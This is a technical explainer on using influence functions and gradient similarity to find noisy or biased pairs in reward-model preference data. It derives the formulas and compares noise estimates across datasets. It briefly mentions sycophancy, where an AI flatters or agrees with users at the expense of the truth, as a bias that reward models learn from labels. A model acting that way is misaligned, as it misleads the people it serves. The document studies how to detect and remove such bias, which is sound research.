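# Using influence functions and gradient similarity to filter noisy preference data for reward models

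## What data are reward models trained on, and how noisy is it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as being helpful or polite. The language model learns from the judgements through a reward model, a second network trained on them to give any answer a single score. The reward model's training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt and two answers, one of which a labeller marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Many of those labels are wrong, biased or arbitrary, and the datasets are too big for anyone to re-read. Training-data attribution can check them with less work. It estimates whether training on each pair makes the reward model better or worse on a small set of trusted pairs, so that an engineer can drop, correct or re-examine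 the most harmful pairs. Influence functions and gradient similarity are two ways of computing that estimate. How much they can help depends on how much noise there is and how much harm it does.

### From judgements to a reward model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a pipeline in which developers collect preference pairs, train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. With both methods, mistakes in the pairs carry over into the finished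 model.

Labellers typically see two answers side by side and rate their preference on a scale, such as from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers often reduce this rating to a binary label before training, marking one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label records only which answer the labeller preferred, so both may be wrong or both good.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) took its prompts from public logs of chatbot conversations, and three to five paid annotators from two contractors independently labelled each sample. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an older dataset used in much of the noise research, has 160,800 training pairs. UltraFeedback used GPT-4 as the judge, with no human involvement. Less is publicly known about commercial data. Lambert outlines a small contract costing about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly batches, with more of the early batches discarded for poor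 quality. He notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

The usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write $r_c$ for the chosen answer's score and $r_r$ for the rejected answer's. The predicted probability that a labeller picks the chosen answer is $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

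$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

The loss depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the two scores. If the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the margin is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller clicked the wrong button and swapped the labels, the margin becomes −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training follows the slope of the loss, whose size is one minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.27 with the right label and 0.73 with the wrong one. When the model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label therefore produces a steeper slope than the right label would, by a factor of 2.7 in this example and 20 at a margin of 3.

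The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. A margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10. Filtering needs two sets of held-out pairs. The method scores training pairs against a small, trusted validation set, and a separate test set is used to measure the final result. If the same set were used for both, the filter would select training data to fit the pairs used to evaluate it.

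Attribution is also difficult for large models because it needs a gradient (the list of slopes of the loss, one per trainable parameter) for every training pair. If a model has eight billion trainable parameters, each gradient contains eight billion numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) shrinks the gradients by freezing the original weights and training two thin matrices beside each large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

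### Slips, bias and disagreement

Label noise means labels that do not match the preference the dataset's makers wanted to record. It comes in at least three kinds, which a filter ought to treat differently.

The simplest labelling errors are slips, where a labeller loses concentration, misreads the guidelines or clicks on the wrong side. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the word "noise" only for this kind of error, which hides a true label. A second look or clearer instructions can generally fix it. Slips occur in both directions, so with enough data they partly cancel out.

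Systematic bias does not cancel, because labellers who like long answers, for example, err the same way every time. The reward model learns this bias along with the preference. Lambert's list of known biases includes verbosity, formatting habits, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth) and prefix bias, where the opening of an answer counts for too much. Lambert thinks length and formatting are easier to detect and mitigate than sycophancy. Attribution will miss a bias if the validation pairs come from the same labellers, because those pairs share the bias and a biased training pair will get a good score.

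Labellers also have real differences in preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in human-labelled preference data into ten categories and found that most cases came from underspecified tasks or the style of the response. If a prompt asks for "an overview" without giving a length, one labeller may want a paragraph and another a page, and neither is mistaken. The paper also found that standard Bradley–Terry reward models do not account for these disagreements. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement under the data, the task and the annotator, and separates systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn, from random variation, which it could not. When each pair has only one label, a developer cannot tell a disputed pair from a mislabelled one.

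People are not very consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Ten people is a very small sample, and some of the mismatches are probably moves to the scale's middle option, "about the same", rather than reversals. The researchers still thought the weak preferences were too unstable to use and tested their models only on the strong ones.

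In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty crowdworkers chose between pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and, on some trials, then had to justify their choice. On 200 of those trials, the page showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. They did not object in 91% of cases. This suggests that many of the original choices were not strongly held, though it doesn't show that they were wrong, because the workers saw only one answer and had nothing to compare it to. The same workers agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

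### How much noise is there?

The figure of 20 to 40% comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, which bases it on a table of error rates from earlier papers. Only one row of that table covers human labels, with error rates of 19 to 37% for crowdworkers on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. The other rows cover AI judges (from 15% to about 41%) and reward models (21 to 37%) on summaries, dialogues and forum answers. The figure therefore mostly reflects how often the machine judges of 2022 to 2024 disagreed with a reference label, and is only limited evidence of how often people make labeling errors.

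*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) gives newer estimates of the noise ratio in five public datasets, ranging from 1.44% to 47.77%. The noise ratio is the fraction of items flagged by Cleanlab, a software library for finding label errors. Cleanlab takes a classifier's predictions for items the classifier was not fitted to, and flags an item when that classifier confidently predicts a label different from the recorded one.

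In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model over several open datasets to measure how often it scored the chosen answer higher. In four of the datasets, it did so only 70 to 80% of the time.

For HH-RLHF there is also a direct comparison of people with people. Wu cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the annotators.

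| Dataset | Who labelled | Estimated noise | What the estimate counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | People | 19–37% | Crowdworkers' labels that depart from a reference | Gao and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% | Single answers that Cleanlab flags | Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% | Single answers that Cleanlab flags | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% | Single answers that Cleanlab flags | Pan and colleagues |
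| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% | Single answers that Cleanlab flags | Pan and colleagues |
| SHP | People | 47.77% | Single answers that Cleanlab flags | Pan and colleagues |
| TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer | Varies | 20–30% | Pairs where a separate reward model ranks the rejected answer higher | Djuhera and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | People | about 37% | Pairs where researchers and annotators differ | Wu |

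These noise estimates are not directly comparable because they come from different methods. UltraFeedback is 6% noisy when measured with Cleanlab and 20 to 30% noisy when measured with the reward model. The gap is wider for HelpSteer.

Part of the trouble is that each sample must be a single answer rather than a comparison, since Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of training pairs. An answer is then presumably labeled "good" even if it only beat a terrible one, and "bad" even if it narrowly lost. A classifier that sees each answer alone will disagree with many labels that were correct as comparisons. And since half the answers are winners and half are losers, a classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half the labels. The 47.77% for SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, is close to that, and may mainly show that nobody can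 predict the winner from one answer.

For the three datasets with low ratios, the labels are numerical ratings (helpfulness, overall quality, severity of harm) that Pan and colleagues split at the median. Whether a rating falls above or below the median is easier to predict from a single text, so these datasets should have fewer flags regardless of label quality.

The reward model check compares pairs, but it can't show which is wrong when the model and the label disagree. Djuhera and colleagues repeated part of the check with a second reward model and got similar results. They suspect that some labels are arbitrary because the two answers are nearly identical. The model and the labels disagreed less in a fifth dataset, which consists of coding problems where one answer may simply contain a syntax error.

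Wu interprets the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on HH-RLHF as a baseline noise rate of 10 to 15%, which looks too low. If every pair had a right answer, and researchers and annotators made mistakes independently and equally often, each group would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time to agree on 63% of pairs (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63). If the researchers were always right, the annotators would be wrong 37% of the time. Many of these pairs may have no right answer, but for crowdworkers' comparisons of ordinary chat answers, a noise rate between a fifth and a third still seems a better guess than the lowest or highest estimate in the table.

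### What does the noise cost?

If noise did little damage, removing it would bring little benefit. Several groups have measured the damage by adding noise on purpose.

Gao and colleagues measured how preference noise affects DPO. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, corrupted 5 to 50% of them, trained a 770-million-parameter language model on the result, and counted how often its answers beat those of the starting model. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The results did not differ significantly across three ways of generating the errors: uniformly at random, more often on close pairs, and through a faulty reward model.

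Wu's March 2026 experiment is the most relevant here because it concerns reward models. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the HH-RLHF training pairs, picked at random, and trained reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss for one pass over the data. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters and five random seeds per condition, and Gemma-2-2B, with two billion parameters and three seeds. Wu left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged.

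Pairwise accuracy fell slowly at first. DeBERTa's dropped by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, then reached chance at 50%, a total loss of 17.4 points. The average margin between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. According to Wu's fitted curves, it had halved at 16.3% swaps for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

Most of the difference follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose labellers would pick answer A over answer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1. If a random 20% of labels are swapped, A wins 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 64% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 0.57. A model that learns this frequency still ranks the pair correctly, so it loses no accuracy, but its margin has shrunk by over 40%. In general, swaps at rate $s$ multiply a pair's lead over 50% by $1 - 2s$, so the preferred answer stays ahead until $s$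 reaches one half. Accuracy does slip a little before then, because smaller leads are easier to lose in a finite sample. A model that fitted the noisy frequencies perfectly would lose half its margin on a weakly preferred pair at 25% swaps, and sooner on a clear one, so the two measured half-points lie on either side of this prediction. Gemma's half-point may be later because of its size, as Wu suggests, but the two models also differ in architecture and training settings, so it's hard to know.

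Noise also made the scores depend more on length. The Pearson correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with no swaps, 0.22 at 10% and 20%, and 0.29 at 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15 because the scores had clustered near zero, but the rank correlation was 0.39. A reward model that has learned nothing about quality still sorts answers by length to some extent. Wu's text overstates the increase by presenting it as a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, since the first figure is a Pearson correlation and the second is a rank correlation.

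Wu tested whether shrunken margins matter when the ranking is mostly right, using best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers, used each corrupted reward model to select one, and graded the selections with the uncorrupted model. The benefit of selection fell as corruption rose, from 0.335 points of reward to roughly zero at 50% swaps. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with N at every level of corruption, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. The uncorrupted model was itself trained on HH-RLHF with all its original errors, so the test measures drift from that baseline, which is not quite the same as a loss of quality.

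Which labels are wrong also seems to matter. Wu again swapped 30% of the pairs, this time choosing either those with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. This is surprising because a wrong label on a clear pair pulls harder on the model, and because Gao and colleagues saw no extra damage from errors concentrated on close pairs. If the result holds up, it makes filtering harder, since the most damaging errors would be in close pairs, where people are least consistent and wrong labels are hardest to recognise. The result needs to be repeated on other data before anyone relies on it.

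The losses in accuracy look small partly because the test set has the same noise as the original training data. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model would score 75%, and measured differences in accuracy would be half the true differences. The 0.9-point loss at 10% swaps could therefore be a true loss of nearly 2 points.

Accuracy falls further on a cleaner test set. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 and scored it on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs for testing reward models. Accuracy fell from 0.843 with the original labels to 0.804, 0.757, 0.722 and 0.532 when they replaced 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the labels with random ones. They drew the replacements evenly from HelpSteer2's seven levels, −3 to +3, so three in seven still landed on the correct side. Replacing half the labels therefore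 reversed only about 21% of them and turned another 7% into ties. At that reversal rate, accuracy fell 8.6 points, compared with 2.5 for Wu.

The comparison is only a rough guide, because Afsharrad and colleagues used a loss for graded preferences instead of plain Bradley–Terry, and their scores fluctuate. When they shifted labels by a single level, which should do little harm, the average varied between 0.808 and 0.846 with no clear trend, so the drop to 0.804 at 25% is barely outside that range. The damage also differed by category. With half the labels arbitrary, accuracy fell from 0.897 to 0.878 on safety questions and from 0.804 to 0.619 on reasoning.

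Reading these curves from more noise to less gives a rough idea of what a filter could gain. On HH-RLHF, accuracy falls more slowly at low levels of added noise than at high ones, so a filter that undid ten percentage points of random swaps in the original data would probably add a point or less of measured accuracy. On a cleaner benchmark, the gain might be a few points. The filter will also discard some good pairs, which will reduce the gain. An experimenter who looks only at pairwise accuracy could easily miss an improvement of that size. In Wu's data, it took several training runs of each model to reliably distinguish one trained with 10% swaps from a clean one. Margins should recover more than accuracy.

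In these studies, experimenters introduced errors at random or by margin, but none introduced a consistent preference for long or flattering answers. Random swaps shrink the better answer's lead without reversing it, whereas a bias that affects only a tenth of the pairs pushes the reward model in the same direction each time, and more data from the same labellers would not remove it. Removing the biased pairs could therefore help more than the curves for random noise suggest, provided that the validation set is free of the same bias.

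## How does an influence function score a preference pair?

The most direct way to find out whether a preference pair harms a reward model is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models' loss on the validation set. Testing every training pair in HH-RLHF this way would take about 18 years at an hour per run. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, call retraining for each removed example "prohibitively slow". Each test would also need many repeats, because two runs on the same data differ by chance, almost certainly by more than the effect of one pair.

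An influence function estimates the result of that experiment from a single trained model. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1974, in work on how far a single observation can move an estimate, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for preference pairs.

### From one pair's weight to the validation loss

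The derivation changes a pair's weight by a tiny amount instead of removing the pair. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on pair $i$ at parameters $\theta$. Training minimises the average loss over all $n$ pairs, $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L_i(\theta)$, and ends at parameters $\hat\theta$. If pair $k$ gets extra weight $\varepsilon$, training minimises $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L_k(\theta)$ and ends at slightly different parameters $\theta_\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes the pair, because it cancels the pair's term in the average.

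At the new optimum the slope is zero:

$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L_k(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Write $\Delta = \theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta$ for the distance the optimum has moved. Over a short distance, the gradient of $R$ changes by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that records how sharply the training loss bends in each direction. The gradient of $R$ at the old optimum was zero, so $\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) \approx H\Delta$. The gradient of $L_k$ also changes a little along the way, but multiplying that change by $\varepsilon$ makes it negligible. With $g_k$ for the pair's gradient at $\hat\theta$, this leaves $H\Delta + \varepsilon g_k \approx 0$, and therefore

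$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g_k$$

The pair's gradient moves the parameters towards lower loss on that pair, and the rest of the training data limit how far they move. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If the curvature is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a gradient component of the same size moves the optimum 16 times as far in the second direction.

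The last step is the chain rule. If $g_{val}$ is the gradient of the average validation loss, moving the parameters by $\Delta$ changes that loss by about $g_{val}^\top \Delta$. The influence score is the predicted fall in validation loss per unit of extra weight:

$$S_k = g_{val}^\top H^{-1} g_k$$

A positive score means that more weight on the pair would lower the validation loss, so the pair is helpful. Removing a pair should change the validation loss by about $S_k/n$. For example, removing a pair with a score of −8 from a dataset of 8,000 should lower the loss by 0.001. Koh and Liang, Min and colleagues, and most other authors use the rise in loss as the score instead, so their signs are reversed and their most harmful pairs have the largest positive values. Min and colleagues also sum the validation losses, while others average them. This rescales every score but does not change the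 ranking.

### What the Bradley–Terry loss adds

Nothing in the derivation so far is specific to preferences. The Bradley–Terry loss enters through the gradients. Its slope with respect to the margin $m = r_c - r_r$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, so the chain rule gives the gradient of a preference pair:

$$g = -(1-\sigma(m))\,(\nabla r_c - \nabla r_r)$$

The first factor, $w = 1-\sigma(m)$, is the probability the model assigns to the labeller picking the other answer. It is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so a pair has little influence, whatever it contains, if the model already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. At a margin of −3, where the rejected answer scores much higher, the factor is 0.95.

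The second factor, $d = \nabla r_c - \nabla r_r$, is the direction in which moving the parameters raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Any change that raises both scores equally cancels out.

Putting these gradients into the influence score, with $j$ running over the validation pairs, gives

$$S_k = w_k \cdot \operatorname{mean}_j \left( w_j\, d_j^\top H^{-1} d_k \right)$$

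The weights are never negative, so the sign of the score depends on the directions. Suppose every validation pair favours the shorter of two adequate answers, but in one training pair the labeller chose a padded answer over a concise one. Raising the reward for padded answers makes the model more likely to misrank the validation pairs, so $d_k$ points against the $d_j$ and the training pair gets a negative score.

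The validation pairs are also weighted, and those that the model already ranks correctly with confidence contribute almost nothing to the average. With 100 validation pairs, the influence score may depend mostly on the few dozen that the model ranks incorrectly or whose two responses it scores almost equally.

Swapping a training pair's labels reverses $d_k$ and changes the weight from $w_k$ to $1 - w_k$. If the recorded label is harmful and the margin is −3, the formula predicts that the swapped label will help only about a twentieth as much as the original harms.

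A model trained for several epochs can also memorise a wrong label. The pair then has a large positive margin and a small weight, so a score computed at the end of training may miss the error.

### Solving for the inverse Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column for every trainable parameter. Min and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B with LoRA, which left 42 million trainable parameters. Its Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries and fill seven petabytes, which makes it too large to invert. But computing the scores requires only the product of the inverse with one vector, $x = H^{-1}g_{val}$. Each training pair's score is the dot product $x^\top g_k$, so $x$ has to be computed only once for the whole dataset.

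Conjugate gradient is a standard way to find such a product without building the matrix. Koh and Liang used it on small image classifiers. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used it on a reward model trained from LLaMA-3.2-1B on about 8,500 pairs of summaries, with about 1.2 million LoRA parameters. They solve $(H + \lambda I)x = g$, where $g$ is a validation gradient and $\lambda$ is a small number called damping. This is the same as finding the lowest point of the bowl-shaped function $\frac{1}{2}x^\top(H+\lambda I)x - g^\top x$, which the algorithm does one direction at a time:

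1. Start with $x = 0$. Set the residual $r$, the part of $g$ still unexplained, to $g$, and make it the first search direction $p$.
2. Compute $h = (H + \lambda I)p$.
3. Add $\alpha p$ to $x$, where $\alpha = r^\top r / p^\top h$ is the step that reaches the lowest point along $p$.
4. Subtract $\alpha h$ from $r$, and stop if what remains is small enough.
5. Otherwise, set the next direction to the new $r$ plus $\beta$ times the old $p$, where $\beta$ is the new value of $r^\top r$ divided by the old one, and return to step 2.

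The second step can compute $Hp$ without forming the full Hessian, because $Hp$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $p$. Automatic differentiation software can calculate it by differentiating the dot product of the gradient with $p$, which takes about as much computation as another gradient. The last step picks directions that do not undo progress along earlier ones. An exact answer can take as many iterations as there are parameters, but far fewer usually give a good approximation.

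Conjugate gradient assumes that the matrix stays the same across iterations, but Fein and Aranguiz-Dias estimate it from a new random batch of 20 training pairs each time. As a result, the search directions are no longer conjugate, and $r$ is no longer the true residual. For this reason, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, call conjugate gradient "inherently a full-batch algorithm". LiSSA, an alternative that repeatedly replaces $x$ with $g + (I - H - \lambda I)x$ after suitable scaling, tolerates random batches but often needs thousands of iterations.

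Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also run the algorithm once for each of their 100 validation pairs and average the resulting scores. If the solutions were exact, averaging the gradients first and solving once would give the same ranking, because multiplying by a fixed inverse matrix is linear. With their noisy batches the two procedures would differ, and averaging 100 noisy solutions probably cancels some of the noise. But with the same number of per-pair Hessian-vector products, a single solve could have used batches of 2,000 pairs, almost a quarter of the dataset, and held them fixed throughout.

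### Does damping keep the bowl upright?

Conjugate gradient also requires the function it minimises to curve upwards in every direction. This means the matrix must be positive definite, with all its eigenvalues (the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions) above zero. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias set $\lambda = 0.01$ "to guarantee positive definiteness", and Koh and Liang used the same value for a network whose Hessian was not positive definite.

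Damping of 0.01 adds 0.01 to every eigenvalue, so it gives that guarantee only if every eigenvalue started above −0.01. An eigenvalue of −0.05 becomes −0.04, which leaves a saddle with no lowest point instead of a bowl. The exact solution then multiplies that direction by −25, and the change of sign makes a helpful effect count as harmful. An eigenvalue of −0.009 meets the condition but becomes 0.001, so the solution multiplies its direction by 1,000 and that direction can dominate the score.

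Differentiating the Bradley–Terry loss twice shows where negative curvature can come from. For a single pair, the Hessian is

$$\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))\,dd^\top - (1-\sigma(m))\,(\nabla^2 r_c - \nabla^2 r_r)$$

Only the second term can curve downwards, because it contains the curvature of the network itself. LoRA doesn't remove the problem, since it multiplies two trained matrices, and even the product of two numbers, $ab$, curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another. The second term has the most weight when the model disagrees with the label, so noisy data could make the problem worse.

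The usual remedy is to drop the second term, which leaves the Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian. Grosse and colleagues point out that adding any positive damping to this matrix makes it positive definite. The approximation assumes that the network's outputs respond almost linearly to small changes in its parameters.

Damping also has the drawback of limiting how far the parameters can move in flat directions. It divides the gradient's component along a direction of curvature $h$ by $h + \lambda$ instead of $h$, which changes little when $h$ is much larger than $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is much larger than all the curvatures, every direction gets nearly the same divisor and the score reduces to gradient similarity.

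### DataInf: averaging the inverses

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid iteration altogether with a closed formula. They first replace the Hessian with the average of $g_i g_i^\top$ over the training pairs, a matrix built from ordinary gradients. They treat each layer of the network separately, ignoring curvature that links one layer to another, and add damping. Then they swap the order of two operations: instead of inverting the average of $n$ matrices, they average the $n$ inverses. Each inverse has a simple form, known as the Sherman–Morrison formula, because $g_i g_i^\top$ has curvature in only one direction. For each layer, the score becomes

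$$S_k \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left( g_{val}^\top g_k - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(g_{val}^\top g_i)(g_i^\top g_k)}{\lambda + g_i^\top g_i} \right)$$

This computation needs only dot products between gradients. It starts with the dot product of the validation and training gradients, then subtracts a correction for gradient directions that many training pairs share.

The first replacement relies on an identity for negative log-likelihood losses, such as the Bradley–Terry loss. The identity holds when the labels come from the model's predicted probabilities, but DataInf uses the recorded labels. For a preference pair, the Gauss–Newton weight on $dd^\top$ is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, while DataInf's is $(1-\sigma(m))^2$, which is larger by a factor of $e^{-m}$ when the margin $m$ is negative and smaller by the same factor when it is positive. DataInf therefore gives a pair with a margin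 of −3 about 20 times the Gauss–Newton weight, and a pair with a margin of 3 about a twentieth of it. Mislabeled pairs are likely to have large negative margins, so the replacement works worst for the pairs that a filter is meant to find.

Swapping the order of inversion and averaging is harder to justify. For example, the inverse of the average of 1 and 9 is 0.2, while the average of their inverses is 0.56. Kwon and colleagues prove that the error is bounded by a quantity that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend the method for LoRA, which trains few parameters per layer. They say the bound may be pessimistic.

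The swap limits how much DataInf can reduce the weights of different directions. Each training pair can reduce the weight of only its own gradient's direction, and has only a $1/n$ share in the average. Across all perpendicular directions in a layer, the reductions add up to at most 100%, so DataInf can cut the weight of at most one of them by more than half. The exact inverse has no such limit. For example, suppose a LoRA matrix has 32,768 entries and the damping is a tenth of the average squared gradient entry, as Kwon and colleagues used. If the gradients are equally long and a direction accounts for 1% of their squared length, the exact inverse shrinks its weight by a factor of about 3,300, while DataInf shrinks it by 1%.

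DataInf scores should therefore be close to gradient similarity unless the training gradients in a layer mostly share one direction. The gradients may well share a direction in practice, since Kwon and colleagues found that DataInf tracked exact influence better than plain dot products did on a smaller language model.

### EK-FAC: splitting each layer's curvature in two

To handle models with up to 52 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues used a different method, eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It relies on the structure of a layer's gradient. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the gradient for one token (a word or part of a word) is a table in which each entry is one input value times one output gradient. Each entry of the curvature matrix is then an average of products of two input values and two output gradients.

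EK-FAC first replaces this average of products with the product of two averages, one over pairs of input values and one over pairs of output gradients. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, two 4,096 by 4,096 tables replace a curvature matrix with 16.8 million rows and columns, and inverting the small tables inverts the large one. This assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the output gradients and, as in DataInf, that layers don't interact. The "eigenvalue correction" then removes some of the resulting error by keeping the principal directions that the two tables imply but remeasuring the curvature along each one from real gradients. Damping adds $\lambda$ to each of these measured values.

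Text requires one more assumption, because a layer's gradient is a sum over tokens. Grosse and colleagues treat tokens as independent when finding the principal directions, and use the true sums only when measuring the curvature. They also sample labels from the model's predictions instead of taking them from the data. For a preference pair, that would mean randomly selecting which answer counts as chosen, with probabilities set by $\sigma(m)$, which avoids DataInf's distortion for wrong labels.

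Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to pretrained models and left fine-tuning on human preferences to later work. More recently, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score examples for supervised fine-tuning, and *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a software library run on models with up to 110 billion parameters. For reward models, EK-FAC looks better founded than DataInf, though a comparison on preference data would have to confirm that.

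### OPORP: shrinking the gradients

Storing a gradient of 42 million numbers for each of 100,000 pairs is impractical. DataInf needs only the dot products between gradients, so Min and colleagues compress each gradient in a way that roughly preserves them. They use a technique that Li and Li (2023) developed in *OPORP*, which stands for "one permutation + one random projection". They shuffle the 42 million entries of a gradient, multiply each by +1 or −1 at random, cut the result into 65,536 bins of about 640 entries, and add up the entries in each bin. They use the same shuffle and signs for every gradient.

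The random signs make the dot product estimate correct on average. Multiplying the bin totals of two gradients multiplies each entry by its counterpart in the other gradient and by every other entry in the same bin. An entry and its counterpart are given the same random sign, so the signs cancel and leave the product that belongs in the dot product. The other products have random signs and average out to zero. This holds for any pair of gradients, with no assumption about the model.

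Compressing the gradients adds random error. By Li and Li's variance formula, 65,536 bins give a standard error of about 0.004 in the estimated cosine between two nearly unrelated gradients. If a training pair's true cosine with the validation gradient is 0.001, the estimate has the wrong sign about 40% of the time. The error hardly matters for a filter that removes only the most extreme pairs, but it makes zero an unreliable cut-off. In an experiment on sycophancy, Min and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between their compressed scores and ordinary DataInf scores.

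Liu and colleagues save space without introducing error by storing a layer's inputs and output gradients separately and computing dot products from them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this takes less space than storing the full gradient if the text is shorter than 2,048 tokens. The method would be little use with rank-8 LoRA, where the gradients are so small that the separate parts take more space for texts longer than about eight tokens.

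### Where the derivation fails for neural networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached an optimum, that the loss is convex and so has only one optimum, and that the change in the pair's weight is infinitesimal. A reward model would come close to meeting the first two conditions if developers froze the language model and trained only a final linear layer. The Bradley–Terry model would then be a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features, and its loss would be convex. Reward models with trained LoRA weights meet neither condition.

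Reward models rarely train to convergence. Min and colleagues made four passes over the data, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias made three. Without convergence, the gradient of $R$ is not zero at the final parameters, and the derivation has an extra term, $-H^{-1}\nabla R$, which describes what further training would do. Koh and Liang show that this term is the same for every training example if the parameters are close to an optimum, so it changes the predicted loss but not the ranking of the examples.

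Without convexity, a model retrained from scratch may settle at a different optimum, while the influence function can only describe how the current one shifts. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced the mismatch between influence scores and retraining in neural networks mainly to the different starting point, the damping and the lack of convergence. Errors from the solver and from treating the response as linear were much smaller in most of their networks, though they did not test a solver as rough as one with 20-pair batches. They argue that the scores instead accurately estimate a narrower effect, which is how the model would change if a trainer reduced one example's weight while keeping the parameters and the predictions on other examples close to their current values.

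Removing one pair from thousands is a small enough change for the third assumption to hold. But filters remove many pairs at once, often 10% of the dataset, and predict the combined effect by adding the separate scores. This sum ignores the curvature lost with the removed pairs. If they supplied half the curvature in some direction, the remaining data constrain the parameters only half as strongly there, and the parameters move twice as far as the sum predicts. This is most likely when harmful pairs share a bias, because their gradients then point the same way. Luo and colleagues found that actually deleting or upweighting examples did not reliably have the effects the scores predicted, and they label their two groups of examples "supposedly helpful" and "supposedly harmful".

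## How is gradient similarity different from a full influence score?

Gradient similarity is the influence score without the Hessian. The identity matrix leaves every vector as it is, so putting it in place of $H$ turns $g_{val}^\top H^{-1} g_k$ into

$$G_k = g_{val}^\top g_k$$

Gradient similarity is a dot product, computed by multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. It is positive if a small training step on pair $k$ would also lower the validation loss. Computing it doesn't require a solver, damping or the assumption that training has converged.

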